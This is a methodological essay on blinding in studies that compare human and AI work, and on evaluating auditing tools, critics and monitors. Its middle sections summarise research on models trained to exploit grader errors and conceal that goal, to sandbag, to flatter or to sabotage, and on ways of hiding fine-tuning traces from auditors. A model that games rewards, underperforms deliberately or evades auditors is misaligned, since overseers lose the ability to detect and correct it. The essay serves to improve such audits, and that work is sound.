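Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether measurable features of style explained the link between detection scores and the experts' preferences. These features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link in the prompted texts and 1.3% in the fine-tuned ones, a share indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the link in the prompted texts could come from prejudice against recognisable AI writing or from faults that nobody measured, such as dull characters. The part explained by clichés is ambiguous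 too, because clichés are both a sign of AI and a good reason to prefer the other excerpt.

The other readers did not penalise detectable text, either because they didn't recognise it or because they didn't mind it. Asking them to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each text would have helped to separate these explanations.

The result for fine-tuned AI is easier to interpret because the MFA-trained readers chose the AI writing more often, which a bias against AI cannot explain. These readers had written excerpts for the study themselves, although they never judged their own, so any loyalty should have favoured the human writing.

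### Rewriting every proposal in one style

An organiser can also hide the AI by rewriting everyone's text, instead of fine-tuning the AI to write differently. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared human and AI research proposals about prompting language models. They recruited 49 researchers to write one proposal each and generated AI proposals on the same topics with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si picked another set of AI proposals by hand. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing the proposals' sources.

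The human and AI authors all followed the same template, which ran from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then edited the proposals into one style. It was allowed to change wording, punctuation and layout, but was instructed to preserve the exact meaning, keep every example and rename nothing.

The instructions made some exceptions. The model had to replace any mention of an older Claude or LLaMA model with the latest version, which removed a possible cue. It also had to delete number-only citations but keep those that named an author. A researcher who cited earlier work by number would have lost some visible evidence of having read it, which might have mattered to reviewers judging novelty.

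Si and colleagues checked the rewriting in two ways, one of which was a small test where experts tried to tell AI proposals from human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The paper does not give the size of this test. If it involved only 20 judgements, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 27% to 73%.

Si also compared every rewritten human proposal with the original to make sure nothing was missing. This check was sensible, but Si knew the source and expected the AI to win, as the paper discloses. The other two authors expected no difference. Someone with no stake in the result would have been a better checker. That person should also check the AI proposals, because a rewrite that repaired a vague AI proposal would bias the comparison just as much as one that damaged a human proposal.

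Length probably remained a cue. Human proposals averaged 902 words and AI proposals 1,186. These figures may predate the rewriting, but the model had instructions not to add or remove details, so most of the difference should remain.

On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was still significant when the researchers averaged the scores for each idea or compared each reviewer's scores for AI and human ideas. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

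Unmasking seems unlikely to explain the whole 0.80-point gap in novelty. The review form didn't ask reviewers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each idea, so the only evidence on whether they could tell is the small test. If they could tell 60% of the time, they would have attributed AI ideas to AI 20 percentage points more often than human ideas. That belief would then have to shift a score by 4 points out of 10 to produce the whole gap. A smaller bias is possible, because the ratings left room for opinion. When the researchers split the reviewers in half and used one half's scores to predict which ideas the other half ranked high or low, they were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

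### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from a human or an AI without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

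| Average score | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended up scoring higher, but the difference is not significant when each idea counts once, so the evidence that the AI's advantage disappeared is stronger than the evidence that it reversed.

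The follow-up also normalised style more thoroughly, because people wrote all 43 papers and the reviewers no longer had the AI's own prose to recognise. The titles may still have revealed the source. Among the eight randomly selected projects that the paper lists, all five AI titles begin with a three-word name and a colon, such as "Adaptive Contextual Pruning:" or "Differential Confidence Mapping:", and none of the three human titles does. A reviewer who noticed this pattern could have guessed the source at either stage. But a label effect that was equally strong at both stages would cancel out of the change in scores, so it would not explain why the AI ideas fell further.

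A more likely reason is that the reviewers had more to judge. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Even if the reviewers in the first study were perfectly blinded, they may have overrated the AI's ideas, because blinding does not help a reviewer predict whether an attractive proposal will work.

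The people who carried out the ideas could be biased too. Those given human ideas spent 113 hours on average, and those given AI ideas spent 94. With so few people, this difference may be due to chance, and reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups. But someone who suspects that an AI wrote their idea might put less work into it, so it would be useful to ask them to guess who wrote it as well.

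### Arguing about the direction of the bias

Organisers who can't hide the source sometimes argue that any bias would work against the study's conclusion. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) makes this argument unusually carefully. It compares 26 human interpreters with five commercial systems that translate speech as it happens, all working from English into Chinese.

Ding and another experienced interpreter agreed on an error score for each output, counting five minor errors as one major error. To hide the source, Ding gave the machine outputs numeric codes and mixed them with transcripts of human interpreters. Each text had five machine outputs and five human transcripts.

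Ding acknowledges that the blinding was only partly successful. The weaker systems sometimes produced nonsense or copied a speaker's hesitations, which experienced raters would probably recognise as machine output. Both problems were more common in an unscripted interview than in a prepared speech.

On the prepared speech, the best system made fewer errors than 22 of the 26 interpreters on one part and 21 on the other. Ding argues that raters who suspected a machine would probably have been stricter, so the system's true performance would be at least this good. On the interview, the same system beat only 3 interpreters on one part and 6 on the other. Ding treats the same bias as a problem for this finding, because the machines were easier to recognise in the interview and stricter rating would have exaggerated the contrast with the speech.

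The argument assumes that raters are harsher on machines. Haverals and Martin's experiment supports this for literary taste, but counting translation errors is a different task. Raters who were impressed that a machine could do the job at all might have let small mistakes pass, which would overstate the machine's performance on the speech.

Rater bias could more easily explain the direction of the gap than its size. In the first part of the interview, the best system had an error score of 14.4, while the professional interpreters averaged 7.9. The system's score included 11 major errors, and the raters would have had to invent six or seven of them to create the whole gap.

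Some of the errors are also hard to dispute. When the speaker said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems translated it as the month of March, and no human interpreter did. A rater can tell from such a mistake that the translation came from a machine, but it is still fair to mark it down.

The study also included a small test of whether knowing the source affected the scores. The human scores in the main comparison came from an earlier round, in which the raters listened to recordings and knew the performers were human. They later rescored 20 of the same performances as transcripts, mixed in with the machine outputs, and the scores barely changed. If raters had been generous to performances they knew were human, those scores should have got worse once the source was uncertain. The test is imperfect because the format also changed, and the raters may have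 remembered the performances or still recognised them as human. It also did not measure whether knowing the source affected the scores for machine outputs.

### Guessing the source before choosing

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 clinicians to guess which of two case reports an AI had written and to say which was better. A case report is an article about an unusual patient, and the paper's system writes one from a doctor's notes and images. Each clinician saw five pairs, and each pair had one report by the system and one that a journal had published about the same patient.

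Of the 32 clinicians, 26 picked out the AI's report in at most three of their five pairs. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the clinicians could not consistently tell the sources apart. They also note that someone guessing at random would get three or fewer right 81.25% of the time, which is the same proportion as 26 out of 32.

The match with chance is weaker evidence of blinding than it looks, because the standard is too loose. The published figure would be the same if the 26 clinicians each got three pairs right and the other six got all five, which is 108 of 160 pairs, or 67.5%. It would also be the same if the 26 got none right and the other six got four, which is only 15%. The low extreme would also indicate poor blinding, since consistently wrong guesses show that clinicians noticed a difference. Reporting the total number of correct guesses, and how many clinicians got each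 score from 0 to 5, would have tested the blinding better.

The order of the two questions also matters. The paper lists the guess about authorship before the preference, both when describing the study and when describing the screen. If the clinicians answered in that order, they had to decide which report was the AI's before saying which was better, and many may have felt that the two answers should be consistent.

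Suppose the AI's report is better in 65% of pairs, but 40% of clinicians choose whichever report they have just guessed was written by a human, while the rest choose the better one. If the guesses are no better than chance, the first group chooses the AI's report half the time. The AI's report is then chosen in 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50% = 59% of all comparisons, which understates its advantage. If the guesses are right 67.5% of the time, the first group chooses the AI's report only 32.5% of the time, and the overall figure falls to 52%.

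Chu and colleagues state that the clinicians preferred the AI's reports more often, but give no percentage. If the clinicians favoured reports they thought were human, their true preference for the AI's reports would be at least as strong as the one they expressed. If they instead favoured reports they thought were the AI's, perhaps because they expected these to be more thorough, and they guessed better than chance, the expressed preference would overstate the true one. A breakdown of preferences by guess would give some indication of which happened, although a clinician might also choose a favourite first and guess to match.

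Four AI judges did a similar task. On average, they identified the system's reports as AI-written 64% of the time and preferred them to the published ones 64% of the time. A judge can therefore recognise a report as AI-written and still prefer it.

Asking for the preference first would protect only the first pair, because the clinicians would then expect a guess and start looking for clues. A better design is to collect all five preferences before mentioning AI, then show the pairs again and ask for the guesses. This keeps the guesses from influencing the preferences, although stating a preference may still affect a clinician's later guess.

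## Testing auditing tools, critics and monitors with human judges

Clinicians can judge a case report without knowing who wrote it, but auditors know which tools they are using. Evaluators therefore usually blind auditors to the flaw that a tool is supposed to help them find.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, some researchers train a flaw into a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

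The teams knew which tools they were using but didn't know the answer. They also had only one model to investigate, and it was flawed, so any team that suspected a flaw would be right that one existed.

The game could not isolate the value of any one tool. The unsuccessful team lacked both the training data and the model's internal activity, so the lack of either could explain its failure. The successful teams combined several techniques, and a clue from one technique can determine how a team uses the next. The teams also differed in skill and luck. If access had no effect and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only prompts.

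A cleaner test would randomly give the tool to some teams and not others, with everything else the same, but this takes many teams. If a tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58%, an evaluator would need about 76 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes recruiting enough expert auditors as nearly impossible. People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time.

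### Auditors that can forget the answer

An AI agent can start every attempt without memory of the last one, so it is blind each time. Anthropic's agents solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many agents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The figures of 35.5% and 58% above are the agent's success rates on this benchmark, the first with ordinary chat and the second with its best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue.

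Because the agent and the models stayed the same, the tools most likely caused the difference. But a tool's effect depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that use a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in models with stronger training against confessing.

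The people who built the tools were not blind either. They refined the tools on 12 of the models by testing whether a tool's output pointed to the true behaviour. The benchmark's main success story for sparse autoencoders comes from one of these 12 models. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. A result on a model that the developers had never used would be better evidence.

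A tool can also change how an auditor works. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries, and missed some behaviours they would normally have found. People might become complacent in the same way, but only a study with human auditors could test this.

### How a planted flaw gives itself away

Researchers often plant a flaw by fine-tuning a model on thousands of texts about one subject, which can also change the model in other ways. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. An auditor would notice this immediately, as a patient notices a side effect such as dry mouth, but it might not reveal what the flaw is. When a model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, two automated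 methods detected its shorter, poorer answers but not the assumption.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a sign that is visible only inside the model. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged its internal activity at each of the first five tokens. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

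trace = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

The traces reflected the planted subject even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the trace translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers added a magnified copy of the trace to the model's activity and asked it for a joke about a barista, it wrote about baking a cake.

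In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent that had the traces and could send five prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. It managed 82% with no prompts. The best agent without traces managed 39% and could send 50 prompts.

A tool that succeeds this way has detected traces of the planting, and it may fail on a flaw that nobody planted. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after chat training that covered many subjects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures a tool by how much it improves an auditor's predictions, says it is unclear whether benefits on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The model in the game by Marks and colleagues was also trained on documents written to plant the flaw. This doesn't show that the teams benefited from traces, but it is a reason not to assume that they would do as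 well on a natural flaw.

### Making planted flaws harder to spot

Minder and colleagues weakened the traces by mixing unrelated web text into the training material. When there was as much web text as planted material, none of the agents could reliably identify even the broad subject. But some models also learned the planted facts less well.

The type of extra text matters. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) mixed in chat conversations, and the models picked up the chat style. Bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of the models' written reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model. They advise against adding chat data without a good reason. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because their models had almost no internal traces to remove and the added text was different.

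Their alternative is to average the fine-tuned model with the original:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one medical model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and made the model more like the original. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to use. Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could tell a fine-tuned model's reasoning from the original's, where 50% accuracy would mean that it could not. Organisers could give people the same test before an auditing game, as Sackett recommended for drug trials.

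Models that learn a flaw from invented documents may, as a side effect, start to treat the fictional companies in them as real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reduced this effect by 30 to 46 percentage points by planting the flaw in an earlier version of the model and transferring the change to the finished one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) checked that flawed models replied in exactly the same form as their clean versions, and removed from error messages any details that could have exposed the added code.

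### Clean models as decoys

If every model in an auditing game has a flaw, the game neither penalizes nor reveals false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a model with no planted quirk and concluded that there was none in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a human team five models. Two of them deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could, and the other three did not. The organisers forbade the team to work out which public model each one came from or to use comparisons between the five as evidence. Team members had to disclose if they accidentally saw any of the answers.

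The organisers also trained harmless oddities into some models. A clean model and a flawed one both overused double negatives, so neither the oddity nor signs of fine-tuning could show which one was flawed.

After up to 160 hours of work, the team had flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two flawed ones, so it was right about one model out of five. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it was right about two. Calling every model clean would have been right about three. Without the clean models as decoys, the first result would have been one flaw found out of two, which would have seemed mediocre rather than worse than guessing.

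The researchers later tried more tools on the same models, after they already knew the answers, so they caution that success is not strong evidence that a blinded team would have won.

Decoys must also resemble the flawed models in other respects. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two clean ones. An AI agent tested the models and scored the transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, then classified all five correctly within two hours.

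The clean models happened to misbehave more than the version of Claude that Anthropic had released. If they had behaved as well as that version, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. Instead, the agent's report and scores pointed to only one. The game therefore shows what a person added to the tool's results, but it can't show whether the tool helped the person, because nobody audited the models without it.

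### Comparing critiques by people and by a model

Raters can judge a critic by its finished critiques, so they don't need to know who or what wrote them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in code. Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing their sources. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time for errors that people had inserted.

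The length of a critique could easily have revealed whether a person or a model wrote it. In the training data, critiques by models averaged 310 tokens and those by people averaged 126. Only one in twenty human critiques was longer than 284 tokens, so a rater who attributed every longer one to a model would seldom have been wrong. Human critiques also contained fewer separate complaints. The raters came from the same pool of contractors who wrote the human critiques, so they knew what those looked like. The rating form had no question where raters could guess whether a person or a model wrote the critique.

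Length also affected a critique's quality, because a critique with more complaints was more likely to include the real error but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones.

The study does contain some evidence of bias. While producing training data, contractors rated critiques based on their own descriptions of the errors, and they typically rated them higher than independent raters did. The researchers made sure that nobody rated their own work in the evaluation.

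For both kinds of error, raters saw a description of a known error and scored whether each critique had found it. They agreed with each other more on this question than on the others. A rater's belief about a critique's source can have little effect on the answer, so the finding that CriticGPT caught more inserted errors than people did is more reliable than the overall preference for its critiques.

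CriticGPT's advantage probably did not come from the choice of errors. The researchers asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each inserted error at least once in three attempts, which made these errors harder for AI. A person had already caught each natural error, so these were easier for people. However, CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted errors, which may help explain its larger lead on them.

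To check whether the inserted errors were obvious, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise altered code. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did better.

People may prefer a critique that does not help them judge the code. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in answers that a contractor had called flawless. When it reported one, a second contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

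The difference has at least three possible causes. The critiques may have revealed real problems, they may have persuaded reviewers of imaginary ones, and the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Giving reviewers placebo critiques, such as plausible complaints about working code, would show how often they accept false alarms.

Another experiment measured accuracy rather than opinion. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming problem would pass a set of tests, and critiques did not significantly help them. The problems were unusually hard and the critic was an early version, so CriticGPT may still be useful. The result nevertheless shows why evaluators should measure correct decisions as well as preferences.

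### Reviewing a monitor's flags

The organiser of a blind review needs to mix in unflagged transcripts, hide the flags, and remove the monitor's scores, reasons and highlighting. Reviewers who see these may check whether the monitor was right instead of forming their own opinion. Reviewers should read the transcripts in random order and apply a written definition of harmful behaviour, and nobody should look up the flags until the reviewers have finished.

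Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers read all 200, along with 200 of the 9,800 unflagged ones, and judge 120 of the flagged transcripts and 2 of the unflagged ones to be harmful. So 60% of the monitor's flags are correct. The unflagged sample suggests that the monitor missed about 98 harmful transcripts and caught about 55% of the total. But with only two harmful cases in that sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 350, and the share caught anywhere from 26% to 91%. Reading more unflagged transcripts would reduce this uncertainty, which blinding does not affect.

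The audit by Treutlein and colleagues comes close to such a review, because Bowman did not know which models were saboteurs. However, he concentrated on transcripts with high scores. This is a sensible way to find a saboteur quickly, but it cannot show how much sabotage the low-scoring transcripts contained. The scores may also have influenced how he read the high-scoring transcripts. The second contractors in the CriticGPT study likewise saw the critique before they judged the answer.

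Reviewers who can't see the monitor's reasons may overlook a subtle problem that it correctly explained. Two-step rating helps here too, with reviewers giving one verdict before they see the reasons and another afterwards. Someone else needs to check any change from "harmless" to "harmful", since it could reflect either better information or persuasion.

### When the user cannot be blind

| Remedy | What it does | What can still go wrong |
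|---|---|---|
| Sham tool | Hides whether the output is real | Users may see through it, or it may mislead them |
| Blind adjudicator | Hides which group produced a finding | Users still know what they have |
| Known answer | Leaves less room for opinion | The flaw may be artificial, and real flaws may count as mistakes |

A sham version of an auditing tool could display features from a different model, in the same viewer and after the same delay. As with other placebo explanations, users may notice the mismatch or follow false leads. False leads can lower performance even when the tool is real. In *AuditBench*, a tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A study with a sham tool therefore also needs a group with no tool.

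An adjudicator has to know the planted flaw to decide whether an auditor found it, but does not need to know which tool the auditor used. In the game by Taylor and colleagues, the referee who scored how clearly the team presented its evidence had also inspected the organisers' models and methods. A second adjudicator who knew neither the answers nor the tools could have scored clarity instead.

A known answer makes scoring easier but can exclude valid findings. Sheshadri and colleagues planted quirks in their models but did not remove the ones already there, so an auditor could report a real problem and get no credit. A blind adjudicator can investigate such reports and count them separately.

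For most auditing tools, the most practical approach is to combine a known answer with a blind adjudicator, because this works even when no one can build a convincing sham tool. Giving every group the same number of hours keeps auditors who believe in the tool from working longer, and recording how auditors spend those hours can show whether those without the tool gave up early.

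## A protocol for a blinded evaluation, worked through with numbers

This proposed protocol combines steps from the cases discussed so far. Nobody has tested the steps together, and the example study is imaginary.

A monitor has flagged 60 transcripts of AI agents at work. An old method and a new method have each produced an explanation of every flag, which makes 120 explanations. Six professional reviewers rate the explanations from 1 to 10 on how much they help a person decide whether the flag was right. Each reviewer rates ten explanations by each method and never sees two explanations of the same flag, so each method gets 60 ratings. The new method averages 6.5 and the old one 6.0. The organisers want to know how much of that half-point difference could come from reviewers recognising the method.

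### Testing the blinding before the study

The organisers first list every cue they can find that might reveal which method produced an output. The old method produces a paragraph of about 200 words that often opens with the same phrase, while the new one produces a list of about 90 words. Both cite suspicious steps in the transcript, but in different formats, and the file names contain the name of the method. The organisers can rename the files and print the citations in one format without losing anything useful. Length and layout are harder to standardise, because they may help the reader.

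A list made by the organisers will miss cues, so other people need to try to break the blinding. Researchers in Zurich ran a separate trial to test blinding, and planned to use the results to inform the blinding of a later trial of back treatments (*Feasibility of blinding spinal manual therapy interventions among participants and outcome assessors*). *Which treatment do you believe you received?* reports the results for 81 people who received real or placebo spinal therapy. After the first visit, Bang's index was 0.50 in the real arm and 0.37 in the placebo arm. This is a large leak, and it is much better to discover it before the main trial.

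Explanations are quicker to test than spinal therapy. Five people who know both methods, and who will not be raters, each read 40 explanations of other flags and name the method behind each one. They don't see the transcripts, so they cannot check whether an explanation is accurate and have to rely on its form and wording. Suppose they are right in 82% of their 200 guesses. If they are equally good at recognising both methods, the gap in belief between the arms is

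gap = 2 × accuracy − 1

or 0.64 here.

The largest acceptable gap depends on the difference the organisers want to detect. Arandjelović (2012), in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, criticised the practice of accepting or doubting a trial based on whether its blinding index passes a threshold. The organisers here instead derive their limit from the bias they will tolerate, which is 0.2 points when the difference they want to detect is 0.5 points. They expect a label effect of about 0.8 points, so the gap can be at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the panel's accuracy at most 62.5%.

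A classifier trained on a few hundred explanations from each method can reveal cues that the panel did not mention, such as a verb that one method uses often. Its accuracy is a poor measure of whether the blinding works, because classifiers can recognise sources that people cannot.

The organisers then have a language model rewrite all the explanations as paragraphs of 110 to 130 words. Someone who doesn't know which method produced which explanation compares each rewritten text with its original and lists every fact that the rewriting lost, added or corrected. The organisers undo these changes and publish how many there were for each method.

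In a second round with new explanations, the panel is right 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. The organisers go ahead, although the top of that interval is above their limit.

### Adding a placebo

Each reviewer also rates ten placebo explanations, five from each method. These are real explanations attached to the wrong transcript.

The placebo explanations show how much of a rating comes from simply looking like an explanation. If they average 5.5, the old method's score of 6.0 is less impressive, because it is only 0.5 points higher.

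Swapped explanations also help to show whether raters recognise a method only because its explanations are better. A swapped explanation keeps its method's style but is almost always wrong about the transcript the rater sees. If raters can still tell which method wrote it, they are probably relying on something other than accuracy.

### Keeping the jobs apart

Nobody who generated, rewrote or checked the explanations should rate them. For example, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, used two annotators who had no part in the experiments. They scored 180 answers in different random orders, without seeing which model wrote an answer, how strongly the researchers had altered that model's activity, or what score an automated judge had given.

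The organisers should also read everything that reaches the raters, including the instructions and practice examples. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AI judges and wrote code to hide which model had produced each answer. In an audit, they then found that an early version of the judges' instructions included the average scores that people had received on each item. Because the study compared models with those same people, the comparison was partly circular until the researchers removed the scores. A practice example in the new method's style could give human raters a similar hint.

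The reviewers finish all 30 ratings before they learn that they will be asked to guess the methods. They then see the explanations again in a new order and answer four questions about each: which method wrote it (with "don't know" allowed), how sure they are, what made them think so, and whether they thought so while rating it. As in the LSD study, guesses made this late may be slightly more accurate than guesses made during the rating would have been.

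The question about reasons follows *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research*, which recommends distinguishing "benign" unmasking, where patients guess from their improvement, from "malicious" unmasking, where they guess from side effects. For explanations, the equivalent distinction is between guesses based on accuracy and guesses based on style. The answers are more useful for finding leaks than for dismissing them, because the reasons people give are unreliable. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, for example, one patient guessed that they were in the control group because the sessions had included as much massage and discussion as they expected.

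The analyst receives the data with the methods renamed X and Y, and works from a plan fixed in advance. The methods named in the raters' guesses need to be renamed the same way. Otherwise the analyst will see that raters guessed "new" more often for X and infer that X is the new method. Blinding the analyst is probably the least important of the precautions. *Developing guidance for a risk-proportionate approach to blinding statisticians within clinical trials* found no evidence that blinding the statistician influenced a trial's reported findings. But in a study this size it takes only a few minutes.

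Finally, the organisers publish each rater's raw guesses. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang note that researchers often don't report enough to calculate a blinding index and cannot supply the data when asked. For the heart-scan trial, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues had to reconstruct the six counts from other figures in the article, and later obtained the actual counts.

Unblinding is harder to account for when a trial didn't measure it. *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (2026) examines two trials that reached conflicting results about an injection to prevent premature birth. Unblinding might explain the conflict, but neither trial measured it, so the researchers couldn't use the standard analysis. They had to infer unblinding from indirect signs, such as reactions at the injection site and the other medicines that doctors prescribed.

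### From guesses to a possible bias

Suppose the reviewers' guesses about the 120 real explanations are as follows.

| Explanation by | Guessed new | Guessed old | Don't know | Bang's index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) |
| Old method | 18 | 30 | 12 | 0.20 (−0.02 to 0.42) |

The formula for bias from the first section uses the gap in average belief between the two arms. A guess of "new" counts as a belief of 1, "old" as 0 and "don't know" as one half. The average belief is then (36 + 6) / 60 = 0.70 for the new method and (18 + 6) / 60 = 0.40 for the old one, a gap of 0.30.

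The gap also follows directly from Bang's indices. Because right guesses, wrong guesses and "don't know" answers add up to the whole arm, the average belief in "new" is (1 + 0.40) / 2 in the new arm and (1 − 0.20) / 2 in the old one. Subtracting gives

gap = (index for new + index for old) / 2 = (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30

With a label effect of 0.8 points, the possible bias is

0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 points

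This is nearly half of the observed difference, and would leave 0.26.

Bang's simulations agree closely with the formula. With indices of 0.4 and 0 and a label effect of 0.4, the formula predicts a bias of 0.08, which is what Bang found. In another set of simulations, belief in the treatment raised outcomes by 0.4 and belief in the control lowered them by 0.2. The formula predicts a bias of 0.12, and the simulation gave 0.13. The two differ slightly because undecided people in the simulation had no bias, rather than a bias halfway between those of the other two groups, and because the arms had different numbers of undecided people.

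### Where the label effect comes from

The guesses contain no information about the 0.8. *Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz, 2026) shows that a blinded study reveals little about what would have happened without blinding. In one of its examples, a dental treatment stopped tooth decay in 56% of children, compared with 46% for the standard treatment, and none of the children knew which they had received. The 10-percentage-point difference is the effect under blinding. If the children had known, the effect could have been anything from −100 to 100 points, based on the data alone. Assuming that the new treatment is never worse narrows the range only to between 0 and 100 points.

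The organisers therefore need a separate label experiment, in which other reviewers rate the same explanations with "new method" or "old method" attached at random. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 113 ratings under each label would be enough to estimate the label's effect to within about 0.4 points. The organisers must tell these reviewers afterwards that some labels were false.

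An effect of 0.8 is plausible. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read a page that overstated, understated or accurately described a chatbot's abilities, and then use the chatbot. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence 0.67 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had read the unflattering one, and its usefulness and ease of use 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, these differences would be about 1.0 and 0.6 points. However, these people had not yet seen anything that could contradict the description, whereas a reviewer has an explanation to read.

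### How far to trust the 0.24

The calculation makes several assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption | Possible bias | Difference left |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Undecided raters would have guessed as well as the others | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Raters who guessed were only 75% sure on average | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Two raters account for the whole leak and have twice the average label effect | 0.48 | 0.02 |
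| Raters guessed from their own ratings | 0 | 0.50 |

How "don't know" answers are scored matters less than it seems. Both arms have 12 of them, so any value assigned to them would cancel out, as long as undecided raters lean the same way in both arms. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial in which undecided patients had to guess. Bang's indices for the two arms changed from 0.15 and 0.31 to 0.38 and 0.08, but their average stayed at 0.23, though with only 26 patients this may be luck.

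Confidence matters more, because the calculation treats every guess as certain. If raters who guess are only 75% sure, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 and the bias also halves. The formula also assumes that a belief affects ratings in proportion to its strength, so that being 75% sure has half the effect of being certain. A rater who acts only on certainty would be less biased than the formula predicts.

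The fourth row shows what can happen when the raters differ. Suppose two of the six recognise nearly everything, with a gap of 0.90 and a label effect of 1.6 points each, while the other four cannot tell the methods apart and have a label effect of 0.4 points each. The average gap is still 0.30 and the average label effect is still 0.8 points, but the bias is (2 × 0.90 × 1.6) / 6 = 0.48 points, almost the whole difference.

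In the last row, the guesses have no effect on the ratings, so subtracting 0.24 would remove half of a real advantage. The placebos can help only a little here, because if raters' guesses about the 60 placebos showed a gap of 0.20, the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.42.

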